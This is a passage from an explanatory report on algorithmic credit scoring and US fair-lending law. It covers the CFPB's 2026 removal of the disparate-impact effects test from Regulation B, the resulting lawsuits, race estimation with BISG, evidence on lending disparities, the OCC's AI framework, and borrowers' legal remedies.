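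They account for how each change affects repayment itself, as well as the score. In tests on real and partly simulated credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to game them. The method assumes a fairly simple model and reliable knowledge of what causes what, which lenders may not have. But it suggests a sensible approach, in which lenders openly encourage changes that make repayment more likely, such as reducing debt, and put less weight on signals that work only while they stay secret.

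Good advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Jabbari (2026) studies this problem in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, where applicants compete for a limited resource. If a lender can fund only 100 loans and many refused applicants improve their scores, the cut-off rises and some of them miss it again. Giving people personalized, safer targets makes the advice more reliable, but they then have to improve more. Competition matters less for Denise, because her lender approves anyone below a fixed level of risk.

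Lenders also have an interest in keeping their decisions final. If every refused applicant could demand a new decision from an employee, small loans would cost more to make, and most of the second decisions would probably be refusals too. Disputes can also be abused. The CFPB describes businesses that try to raise credit scores by disputing accurate information, which can sometimes work because bureaus must delete whatever they can't verify. These are good arguments for screening out baseless requests, but they are much weaker against someone like Sheppard, who has a letter from the loan's own account manager.

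Finally, a refused borrower can apply to another lender. For Denise, this could work better than arguing about how much weight the lender gave her typing errors, since many lenders don't record them. It works badly when the mistake is in shared data, because the next lender may buy the same report or score. Each application can also add an inquiry to her file, and Experian advises people with too many recent inquiries to wait at least a few months before applying again.

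Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran in Arkansas, had been paying his mortgage for a decade. He told ProPublica that the credit bureaus had wrongly deleted his mortgage history and refused to restore it. He tried several lenders to refinance his home or car, and each told him he did not have enough years of credit.

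## Does the Equal Credit Opportunity Act still reach algorithms that disadvantage a group without intent?

Abdul-Bey could see that something was missing from his own file, but no single applicant can see that a lender's model rejects an unusual share of Black applicants, women or older people. Every fact in the rejected applicants' files may be correct. For almost fifty years, Regulation B left room to challenge such a model without proving that anyone meant to discriminate, but it stopped doing so on July 21, 2026.

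### How a model can pick up race without any data on it

Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants belong to one ethnic group, so the odds that a random applicant belongs to it are 3 to 7. The lender doesn't record ethnicity, but it does record ZIP codes, colleges and browsing habits. Suppose also that one particular ZIP code, one college and one browsing habit are each twice as common inside the group as outside it. If the three signals are otherwise unrelated, each one doubles the odds. An applicant with all three has 24 to 7 odds of belonging to the group, or a probability of 77%. A model with hundreds of inputs could predict group membership considerably more accurately.

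A model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it. The software that builds the model searches for anything associated with default in past loans. If members of the group defaulted more often, perhaps because they had less family money to fall back on after losing a job, signs of membership help predict default. The model will give those signs some weight, so an applicant from the group may lose points for them despite having plenty of savings.

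A lender that uses education data might disadvantage Black borrowers without intending to. In *Educational Redlining* (2020), the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared Upstart's quotes for hypothetical borrowers who differed only in where they had studied. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more on a five-year, $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University.

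A few loan quotes can't establish a pattern. Upstart tested its model against a traditional one under its no-action letter and found no disparities for minority, female or older applicants that called for further analysis. The quotes and the test results are compatible, because a model can set higher prices for Howard's graduates and still produce outcomes for Black applicants as a whole that are no worse than a traditional model's.

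### Why deleting inputs may not help

If a lender removes a proxy for race, such as ZIP code, and retrains the model, most of that proxy's weight shifts to other inputs that carry the same information. In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), law professor Talia Gillis calls it the "input fallacy" to believe that deleting race and its proxies from the data will remedy the disadvantage.

In *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019), Gillis and Spiess used simulated defaults based on Boston mortgage applications to test whether removing race from a model's inputs would change the gap in predicted risk between white and minority applicants. The gap hardly changed, and also removing the ten variables most correlated with race made little further difference.

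Many proxies for protected characteristics are also legitimate predictors of repayment. Income is correlated with race, but it also affects whether someone can repay a loan. A lender that removed every input correlated with a protected characteristic would have very few inputs left.

Deleting sex from a model can even make matters worse. Suppose some women have short credit files only because the family's accounts were in their husbands' names, so a short file is a weaker sign of risk for women than for men. A model that doesn't know an applicant's sex has to apply the same average penalty to everyone with a short file, which is too harsh on the women. The lender could fix this by including sex in the model, but ECOA forbids that.

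Gillis proposes testing outcomes instead. A regulator would run each lender's model on the same set of hypothetical borrowers, then check whether similar borrowers get similar prices and whether the model widens the gaps between groups compared with some baseline. The regulator wouldn't have to work out why an email provider affects the score, and the results wouldn't depend on who applied to each lender.

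Someone would still have to decide which borrowers count as similar, and that choice could determine the result. Two people with the same income and credit bureau file are similar on those measures, but not on savings if one has much more. It would also be hard to build a realistic test population for browsing data, which changes quickly and differs between websites.

### A less discriminatory model and what it costs

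Suppose Denise's lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups and tests its current model against an alternative that gives more weight to bank data and less to device signals. The lender sets both models to approve the same total number of people. All figures are invented.

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A | 600 (60%) | 560 (56%) |
| Approved in group B | 420 (42%) | 460 (46%) |
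| Group B's approval rate divided by group A's | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| Defaults among the 1,020 loans | 51 | 54 |

Each default costs the lender $3,000, or 60% of a $5,000 loan. The alternative therefore costs it $9,000 more, or about $9 per loan.

People who test lending models call the third row the adverse impact ratio. Under federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and many testers use the same threshold for lending, although it has never been a rule for credit.

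A developer can find such an alternative by training many models with different inputs, or by penalizing group differences during training. The developer needs to know or estimate each past applicant's group to compare the models, but the chosen model can score applicants without that information. Since many models can predict about equally well, there may also be an alternative that is no less accurate, and a lender would have little excuse for not using it.

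Cases are harder to judge when a less discriminatory model is slightly less accurate. After the *Educational Redlining* report, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for fair lending problems. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the two still disagreed about whether Upstart should adopt a less discriminatory model that might be slightly less accurate.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) argue that no purely numerical definition can resolve such disputes. A model that looks fairer and equally accurate on old data may be neither on new applicants, so the law also needs a test of what was reasonable. They also find mathematical limits on how efficiently a lender can search for less discriminatory alternatives, but consider those limits weak.

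### The effects test, from 1977 to 2026

What a lender should give up for a smaller gap mattered because the Federal Reserve Board had written, in a January 1977 footnote to Regulation B, that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to lenders' decisions about creditworthiness. The test came from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing test score for better jobs. The requirements kept out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Supreme Court held that they were unlawful whatever the company's motives.

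The Board explained the test in an official comment in 1985. Under the comment's final wording, which NCLC reproduces, a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal unless it met a "legitimate business need that cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. In the comment's example, a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit might exclude more women and minority applicants, but the lender could probably keep the rule if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness.

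Denise's lender would have had trouble with the last part of this test. Its model has a large effect on group B, but predicting default is a legitimate need. The parties would have disputed whether the alternative meets that need "as well" when it costs $9 more per loan. The regulation never included a number, but the word "reasonably" suggests that a trivial loss of accuracy wouldn't have excused the lender.

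In 1994 the Justice Department, the housing department and the main banking regulators jointly accepted that ECOA covers disparate impact. That remained the federal position until April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed its rule change in November 2025 and adopted the disparate-impact provisions as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

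Regulation B now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB also deleted a warning, in its comments on credit scoring, that neutral factors in a scoring system could be challenged under the test. It kept the adjacent statement that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively and thus avoid problems of disparate treatment", so the official guidance on these systems is now mostly reassuring for lenders.

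### What the words of the statute allow

ECOA makes it unlawful to "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race, sex and the other listed characteristics. The CFPB argues that these words refer to a lender's reasons, not its results.

The CFPB relies mainly on *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court pointed to language about the consequences of an action in the Act's ban on refusing to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. The employment laws have a similar phrase about actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, but ECOA has no such phrase. The CFPB also cites a part of the federal law on age discrimination at work that, like ECOA, simply bans discrimination. In 2005, the justices agreed that this part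 did not cover disparate impact.

Critics reply that the phrase "on the basis of" itself covers discriminatory effects, because the Court used it in *Griggs* just before Congress wrote ECOA. This is one of their weaker arguments because, as the CFPB notes, the Court used "on the basis of" and "because of" interchangeably in that decision.

Their argument from the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans is much better. That section bans discrimination in real-estate lending "because of race" and other characteristics and, like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, doesn't mention effects. The Supreme Court nevertheless held in *Inclusive Communities* that it covers disparate impact. It isn't obvious why nearly the same words should have a narrower meaning for a car loan than for a mortgage.

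The CFPB answers that the Court said very little about this section and relied on its context. The same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal. ECOA's exemptions, by contrast, allow practices that would otherwise be open discrimination, such as asking about marital status in some cases or counting age in a sound scoring system. This distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraiser exemption well after it wrote the section.

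The two sides also disagree about ECOA's clause on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. Critics take this to mean that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the clause might distinguish between degrees of intent, such as malice and recklessness. A simpler answer is that a lender can break ECOA's rules on refusal letters by accident, as General Motors Acceptance Corporation may have done with Terry Fischl, so the clause makes sense even if the act doesn't cover disparate impact.

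Legislative history supports the critics. The Senate committee wrote in 1976 that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, not only the lender's reasons for adopting them, and it cited *Griggs* as a guide. The House committee's report supported the same reading. Commenters also told the CFPB that Congress had dropped a definition of "discriminate" in 1974 after a witness warned that it might imply a requirement of intent. They added that Congress had rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 to limit ECOA to intentional discrimination.

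By the CFPB's own account, Congress reenacted the whole statute in 1976, so that year's committee reports accompanied the text now in force. This weakens the objection from the rule's supporters that the reports came two years after Congress wrote the key words. The CFPB's more basic objection to relying on the reports is that they are not law, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability in a civil rights statute based on legislative history alone.

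Few appeals courts have examined the question. The CFPB counts two that accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA and two that assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The Supreme Court later vacated one of the two decisions accepting the claims, on other grounds. None of the four courts closely analyzed ECOA's text. By contrast, before Congress amended the Fair Housing Act in 1988, all nine appeals courts that had considered the issue agreed that the act covered disparate impact, and the Supreme Court gave that agreement some weight.

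The CFPB's reading of the statute is reasonable, but it isn't the only plausible one. Under *Loper Bright*, judges will decide for themselves which reading is correct. The critics have better evidence of what Congress intended in 1976, but the current Supreme Court usually gives more weight to the statute's text.

### Would lenders count race to avoid counting race?

The CFPB also argues that the effects test undermines ECOA's purpose. A lender that fears a lawsuit over its results has to measure them by race, and may change its policies in response. The agency thinks this could push lenders into racial balancing, which would raise constitutional problems, and could deter them from adopting new methods that would expand credit. It adds that the test could burden developers and users of AI models.

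Opponents answered that the CFPB had given no examples of lenders doing this. They also argued that lenders, unlike colleges, don't have a fixed number of places to fill, so approving one person doesn't mean refusing another.

Whether that is true depends on the lender. In the example above, Denise's lender kept its total approvals constant, so 40 more people in group B got loans and 40 fewer in group A did. If it had kept group A's approvals at 600 and accepted some more defaults, nobody would have lost a loan. The alternative model scores every applicant by the same formula, without knowing anyone's group, which is very different from a quota.

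This issue is more urgent for lenders under the new official comment, which still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if the lender chose them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected characteristic. Someone in group A whom the alternative model refused could argue that the lender adopted it to advantage group B. The lender could reply that it had removed an unnecessary disadvantage. Nobody knows which argument a court would accept, so a cautious lender might decide it is safer not to look for alternatives.

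Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results, partly because other laws still require attention to disparate impact. The agency declined because it thought that proper guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority to explain other agencies' laws.

### What federal law still covers

A lender that picks an input to keep out a protected group still violates ECOA, even if the input looks neutral. If a manager at Denise's lender added email providers to the model because he wanted fewer older customers, that would be disparate treatment.

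The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in home lending, which according to NCLC includes home equity loans, other loans secured by a home, and loans to repair or improve one. It doesn't cover products such as personal loans, credit cards and ordinary car loans (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026). Denise wants $5,000 to repair her car and pay off a card, so the Act doesn't help her, though it would if she wanted the same amount from the same lender to repair the roof of a house she owned.

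The Fair Housing Act also protects people with disabilities and people with children, which ECOA does not, but it leaves out age, marital status and income from public assistance, which ECOA covers. A mortgage model that unintentionally disadvantages people over 62 can therefore no longer be challenged for disparate impact under either Regulation B or the Fair Housing Act. State laws fill some of these gaps.

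The protection for mortgages may become harder to use. In January, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its disparate impact regulations and leaving the subject to the courts (HUD (2026)). *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), from the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups, urged HUD to keep the regulations. A later HUD notice addresses both the January proposal and the department's separate rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs.

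HUD can't overturn *Inclusive Communities*, so borrowers could still sue over a mortgage model if HUD repealed its regulations. But they would no longer have written rules on what each side has to prove, and would have to work those out from court decisions.

### The two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, sued the CFPB in Washington on May 27, 2026. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the companies provide statistical analysis, software and other help with fair lending compliance. They have a commercial interest in the outcome because the effects test gave lenders a reason to buy their services. When it announced the suit, the Alliance named lenders' algorithms among its main concerns.

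The plaintiffs argue that ECOA covers disparate impact and that the CFPB had no power to say otherwise. They also object that the agency allowed only 32 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and did not fully analyze the rule's effects on small businesses. The CFPB answers that the number and quality of the comments show that people had enough time, and that the rule's effect on small firms was too slight to require a full analysis. The plaintiffs also say that the CFPB's acting director had no authority to act as director.

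The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule took effect on schedule. Both sides are asking Judge Beryl Howell to decide the case without a trial. The plaintiffs' next brief is due December 22, and the CFPB's, the last one, is due January 12, 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). A decision is therefore unlikely before 2027.

The National Urban League and its co-plaintiff filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, so it is at an earlier stage. Like the first suit, it also challenges the rule's changes on discouragement and special credit programs. Rouzer reports that NCLC is one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, so it is not a neutral critic of the rule.

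The choice of court could matter. An appeal from Judge Howell's decision would go to the federal appeals court in Washington, one of the two that assumed without deciding that ECOA covers disparate impact. That court did so in a 2006 case, where it also noted that the act has no language about effects. An appeal from Massachusetts would go to the federal appeals court in Boston, which is not among the four that the CFPB lists as having addressed the question. If the two courts disagreed, the Supreme Court would be more likely to take up the issue.

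Consumer Finance Monitor predicts that the case will reach the Supreme Court anyway, and that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. That would leave borrowers worse off than they are now. A later administration could restore the effects test to Regulation B through ordinary rulemaking, but if the Supreme Court rules that ECOA doesn't include the test, only Congress could restore it.

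The plaintiffs could also win without a ruling on what ECOA means. If Judge Howell found only that the CFPB had skipped a required step, she could set the rule aside on that ground, and the agency could start the rulemaking again.

### Proving intent when software chose the inputs

Until a court intervenes, a borrower relying on the current Regulation B has to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. Jesse Van Tol, who leads the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, told American Banker that discrimination will be "much tougher to prove" (*CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

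In a traditional case, a borrower might prove intent with a loan officer's email, or by pointing to a white customer with the same finances who got a better offer. Neither is likely to exist at Denise's lender. The model scores every application with the same formula, so anyone with the same data would get the same result. Software set the weights, and the developers may never have discussed race, sex or age.

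The law is less clear when a lender knows that its model harms a group. Suppose a test shows that the device data predicts default mainly because it tracks age, and the lender keeps using it because it is profitable. The lender knows this will hurt older applicants but doesn't want to hurt them. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring, the Supreme Court held that discrimination is intentional only if the decision-maker acted at least partly because of the harm to a group, and not merely in spite of it. If courts read ECOA the same way, the lender could probably keep using the device data. If they don't, the test results could be the best evidence against it. Either way, a lender faces less legal risk if it never runs the test.

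Statistics may still help a borrower prove intent. One industry group told the CFPB that some evidence from disparate-impact cases could be useful in a disparate-treatment case, for example when a lender adopts a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason. Others asked the agency to declare that statistical imbalances alone are never enough. The CFPB refused this request too and left the courts to decide what evidence is sufficient.

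### Estimating race from a name and an address

Even producing those statistics requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Age is easy to determine because lenders normally have applicants' dates of birth, but race is much harder because lenders generally may not ask about it outside mortgage lending.

Testers usually estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with census figures on how common a surname is in each racial group, then adjusts for where the person lives:

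P(group | surname, block) = P(group | surname) × P(block | group) / (the sum of the same product for every group)

Suppose 40% of people called Walker are Black and 60% are white, ignoring other groups, and that 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans live on Denise's block. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate on the block gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The estimated probability that Denise is Black is therefore 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. The tester can count her as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one, or put her in the more likely group.

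Assigning people to the wrong group can hide a disparity. The lender's current model approves 60% of group A and 42% of group B. If a third of the people the tester assigns to group B actually belong to group A, group B's approval rate will appear to be 48%. The ratio of group B's approval rate to group A's then rises from 0.70 to 0.80, which makes the model seem acceptable.

The method can also exaggerate the gap between the groups' scores. If the model penalizes certain neighborhoods, the people the tester assigns to group B will tend to be those who live there. Members of group B who live elsewhere, and who get better scores, are more likely to be counted in group A.

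The CFPB used this kind of estimate in its 2013 case against Ally, a large auto lender, which agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest markups for minority borrowers. The industry has resented such cases since then, and one group's comments on the proposed rule cited the agency's allegations against auto lenders as an example of how regulators could abuse the effects test.

### How large are the gaps?

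Most of the good evidence comes from mortgages, because mortgage lenders record race. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) separates discrimination from credit risk by using loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These companies guarantee many US mortgages against default and charge the lender a fee that depends mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. The lender therefore has no credit-risk reason to charge different rates to two borrowers with the same score and loan-to-value ratio.

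They found that Black and Latino borrowers still paid significantly more than other borrowers in the same position. They estimated the extra cost at over $450 million a year across these loans and federally insured ones. An often-quoted 2019 draft had estimated $765 million and concluded that online lenders discriminated 40% less than traditional ones. In the published version, the gap at online lenders was about the same as elsewhere for loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only for some federally insured loans.

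Even these results are open to dispute. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) also used data on discount points, the upfront payments that buy a lower rate. In its sample of federally insured loans, minority borrowers paid higher interest rates but fewer points, and the two differences canceled out. A researcher who compares only interest rates could mistake the higher rates for discrimination.

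In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted default on US mortgages with logistic regression and with machine learning, then estimated which borrowers would gain if lenders switched to machine learning. They estimated that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely to gain than white and Asian borrowers, and that the switch would widen differences in interest rates both between and within groups.

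Most of this effect came from the models' greater flexibility in fitting the relationship between ordinary inputs, such as income and loan size, and default, rather than from reconstructing race. Even a perfect ban on proxies would have left most of the gap in place. The effects test could have applied to it, because that test depended only on the result, the business need and the alternatives. But the study simulated a market, and it used only traditional mortgage data, so bank data might have different effects.

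More recent figures on mortgage denials are consistent with the older work. Rouzer cites a New York attorney general's report that, as of 2023, applicants of color were more likely to be denied a mortgage than white applicants regardless of credit score, income and loan size. We can't tell from this finding whether people or models caused the difference, or whether it would shrink if the comparison included savings and job history.

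Language models have produced some of the clearest disparities, although only in experiments. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2024) took real loan applications, varied the applicant's race and credit score, and asked models from three leading companies for a decision. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gaps were largest for people with low credit scores.

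Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates. Those models are several generations old, and current ones may behave differently. The experiment also gave them the applicant's race, which a lender couldn't legally consider. But a lender that gives a language model whole documents may unintentionally include names, addresses and colleges. An instruction to be unbiased is useful only if the lender checks the results.

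## Who enforces these laws now?

Suppose Denise wants to check whether her lender's model disadvantages a group. In the earlier example, the model refuses 40% of applicants in group A and 58% in group B. If she compared results from ten applicants in each group, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that group B did at least as well as group A. She would need about 120 people from each group for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap, and more to rule out differences in income or credit history as the explanation.

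A bank examiner can ask for the loan applications, the model and the lender's own tests before anyone complains. Much of ECOA's protection against biased models therefore depends on what regulators choose to look for.

### What regulators look for

In an April 2024 joint statement published by the Justice Department, nine federal agencies explained how they used existing law against harmful automated systems. The CFPB pointed to its two circulars on the reasons lenders give for refusing credit and to a possible rule on data brokers. The FTC noted that it had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

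The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars and the data broker proposal. The statement's main legal point still holds, because Congress has not exempted algorithms from either act. But according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement. It was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

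The OCC, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact. The FTC stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). So neither the CFPB nor the FTC, the two agencies that matter for Denise's loan, still pursues these claims.

Direct evidence is usually a policy or message that reveals a discriminatory aim. The CFPB's approach follows from its reading of ECOA. If the act covers only intentional discrimination, examiners who search for unintended gaps are spending their time on lawful conduct. But the approach probably also makes intentional discrimination harder to catch, because an odd pattern in the loan data often gives examiners a reason to look for such evidence.

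### How much the CFPB can examine

The CFPB had about 1,700 employees at the start of 2025. That April it tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of them, and a federal judge blocked the dismissals.

An internal CFPB memo on priorities from the same month called for half as many examinations and a return to the 2012 balance, when 70% of the agency's supervision concerned banks and 30% concerned other companies. By 2025, more than 60% concerned other companies. If the CFPB carried out both changes, it would examine nonbanks at most about a quarter as often as before. The memo also ruled out bias cases based only on statistics and limited racial discrimination cases to those with "actual identified victims".

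The memo was better news for people with errors in their credit files, because it ranked violations by furnishers second among the agency's priorities, after mortgages.

The CFPB might not have routinely examined Denise's lender even before the cuts. The agency can routinely examine mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size, but for most other products it must first define which companies in a market are large enough to examine. It has never done this for ordinary personal loans. It can still designate an individual lender as risky and examine it, or investigate it for a suspected violation.

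The FTC has no examiners. It investigates and sues particular companies, so it usually needs a complaint, a news story or a tip to open a case. Few people outside the lender's own staff can supply a tip about how a model affects a group. The states that license a nonbank personal lender are the most likely to send examiners.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

Banks get more attention from regulators. *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners now raise AI in every bank examination. They ask where banks use it in higher-risk areas such as lending, which companies supply it, and who oversees it. The regulators were relying on existing rules at the time, including consumer protection law.

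On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for this work. The accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), is titled after the agency's new name for AI, which comes from a recent executive order. The OCC (2026) lists credit decisions first among the activities the framework covers. It suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. A simple program that can move money could therefore need stricter controls than an advanced one that only drafts internal documents.

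The framework sets no new requirements. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the section on compliance, which states that using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. The section adds that complex, opaque systems can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. A national bank that refused Denise would still owe her accurate reasons under ECOA.

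Most credit models are largely outside the framework. In a footnote, the OCC says the framework applies more to generative and agentic AI, and that the principles in an earlier bulletin apply to other models. An XGBoost model that estimates default risk is neither generative nor agentic. The framework would matter more if a bank used a language model to read applicants' documents or an AI agent to process their applications.

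For an ordinary credit model, examiners mainly rely on model risk management. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) describes this as including independent validation, documentation and continued monitoring. These checks are mainly meant to protect the bank from a model that doesn't work. A model can predict default very well and still produce misleading reasons for its decisions or disadvantage a group.

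Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework on November 23. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group's main objection is that the framework ignores the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. Evan LeFlore, the group's director of AI, asked how a bank can claim "its processes are credible" if it can't explain a refusal.

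His colleague Phillip Basil also argued that the framework omits the principle that directors and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and that it is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

Basil seems to be partly right on both. The framework does mention directors and senior managers, but in Morrison Foerster's summary they "may" identify accountable executives and set an appetite for AI risk, which is much weaker than holding them responsible. Elsewhere, the OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category and says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it. These passages don't strictly contradict each other, since a bank may set a risk appetite it isn't required to set, but its risk department could reasonably wonder what the OCC wants.

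The OCC says it chose this approach because the technology is changing quickly, banks differ, and regulation should be neutral between technologies. It plans to update the framework regularly. These are good reasons not to write detailed rules about AI agents, since such rules would probably be out of date within a year. They are less persuasive for refusal letters, because lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s and an examiner could compare a sample of letters with the model's output whatever kind of model the bank uses.

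Before the framework came out, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a more optimistic view. He argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely.

The OCC's recent practice supports his point about the tools. In a speech, the OCC (2024) described sending specialists in complex models to help examine fair lending at banks that had begun using machine learning in underwriting. Naimon and Stapleton (2024), in *3 Ways To Limit Risks Of Black-Box AI In Financial Services*, quote Michael Hsu, then the acting Comptroller, who put the applicant's question as "Why was I denied?" The same specialists could still test whether the reasons a bank gives for a denial are accurate, but the OCC no longer wants examiners to test a neutral model for disparate impact.

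### What a borrower can win in court

If no agency acts, Denise can sue. Suppose this lender would have charged her 22% interest on a three-year, $5,000 loan, but after it refused her, she borrowed the same amount elsewhere at 30%. The refusal cost her about $770 in extra interest. She could claim that amount as actual losses under either act if she proved a violation that caused them.

For a willful violation of the FCRA, a borrower can recover $100 to $1,000 instead of actual losses, which mainly helps people who can't prove what the violation cost them. ECOA has no minimum award, though a court can add punitive damages. In a large class action, the cap on punitive damages leaves little for each person. If a lender using a model unlawfully refused 10,000 people, the maximum of $500,000 would come to $50 each. Actual losses aren't capped, but each person may have to prove their own.

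The FCRA award is also harder to get when the law is unclear. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company does not willfully violate the act if it followed a reasonable interpretation of it, even a mistaken one. Few courts have considered companies like the one that sold Denise's social media score, so that company could argue that it reasonably believed it was not a consumer reporting agency. If a judge found that belief reasonable but wrong, Denise could recover only what she lost through the company's negligence.

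Under the FCRA, a borrower has two years to sue from the day she discovers the violation, but no more than five years from the violation. If she found out after four years that a company had confused her with someone else, she would have one year left. ECOA allows five years from the violation, regardless of when she discovers it. A victim of discrimination gets up to another year if a federal agency or the Attorney General starts a case within those five years, so fewer victims get this extension when the government brings fewer cases.

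### Who has been harmed enough to sue

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can bring these cases in federal court. TransUnion sold lenders an alert for customers whose names resembled those on a Treasury Department list of terrorists and drug traffickers, comparing only first and last names. After a car dealer saw the alert and refused to sell him a car, Sergio Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. A jury awarded them more than $60 million.

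The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that plaintiffs can sue in federal court over a violation of the FCRA only if it caused them concrete harm. TransUnion had sent businesses reports about 1,853 members of the class, so those members could sue over its failure to use reasonable procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because nobody outside the company had seen their false alerts during the period in question.

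Denise would pass this test for a false social media score because the data company sold it to a lender that then refused her. She could not sue in federal court over a false score that the company calculated but never sold.

The federal standing rule also makes ECOA's duty to give reasons harder to enforce. In 1984, the Jochums could sue simply because their lender had sent no written reasons. An applicant today would probably also have to show that the missing reasons hurt her, for example that she would have corrected a mistake and got the loan. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so applicants can bring some of these claims there instead.

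### Arbitration and class actions

An arbitration clause sends a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and usually bars class actions. That bar matters a lot when each person has lost only a few hundred dollars. Federal law bans arbitration clauses in most home loans, but not in personal loans or credit cards. In 2017 the CFPB issued a rule that would have stopped many financial companies from using these clauses to block class actions, but Congress repealed it before companies had to comply.

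A refused applicant never signs a loan agreement, but she may have accepted an arbitration clause in the website's terms when she applied. To enforce it, the lender would have to show that she had fair notice of the terms and agreed to them. The data company has no contract with her, so it would usually have a harder time forcing her into arbitration.

The credit bureaus have contracts with some of the people in their files. Experian has persuaded several courts to send FCRA claims to arbitration because the consumer had signed up for its credit monitoring service. Someone who joins such a service to look for errors could therefore lose the chance to sue over them.

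Despite these obstacles, federal consumer protection cases reached a ten-year high in 2025, partly because of credit reporting disputes, according to Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High*. The figures come from the legal analytics company Lex Machina, which expects AI tools to prompt more grievances. The growth shows that people regularly use the FCRA's private remedies, but not that borrowers are successfully challenging algorithms, because credit reporting disputes also include cases about someone else's debt appearing in a credit file.

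Equifax recently agreed to pay $100 million to end a class action in federal court in Georgia over inaccurate credit scores, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*. A coding error at Equifax caused lenders to receive the wrong scores for three weeks in 2022. The company said at the time that fewer than 300,000 people had their scores change by 25 points or more.

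Equifax's error was unusually well suited to a lawsuit. Equifax is plainly a consumer reporting agency, it had sent the scores to lenders, and one fault affected many people in the same way. The plaintiffs could also compare each wrong score with the one Equifax's system should have produced. Denise could not make that comparison if the model that produced her social media score had worked as designed.

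### What states can do

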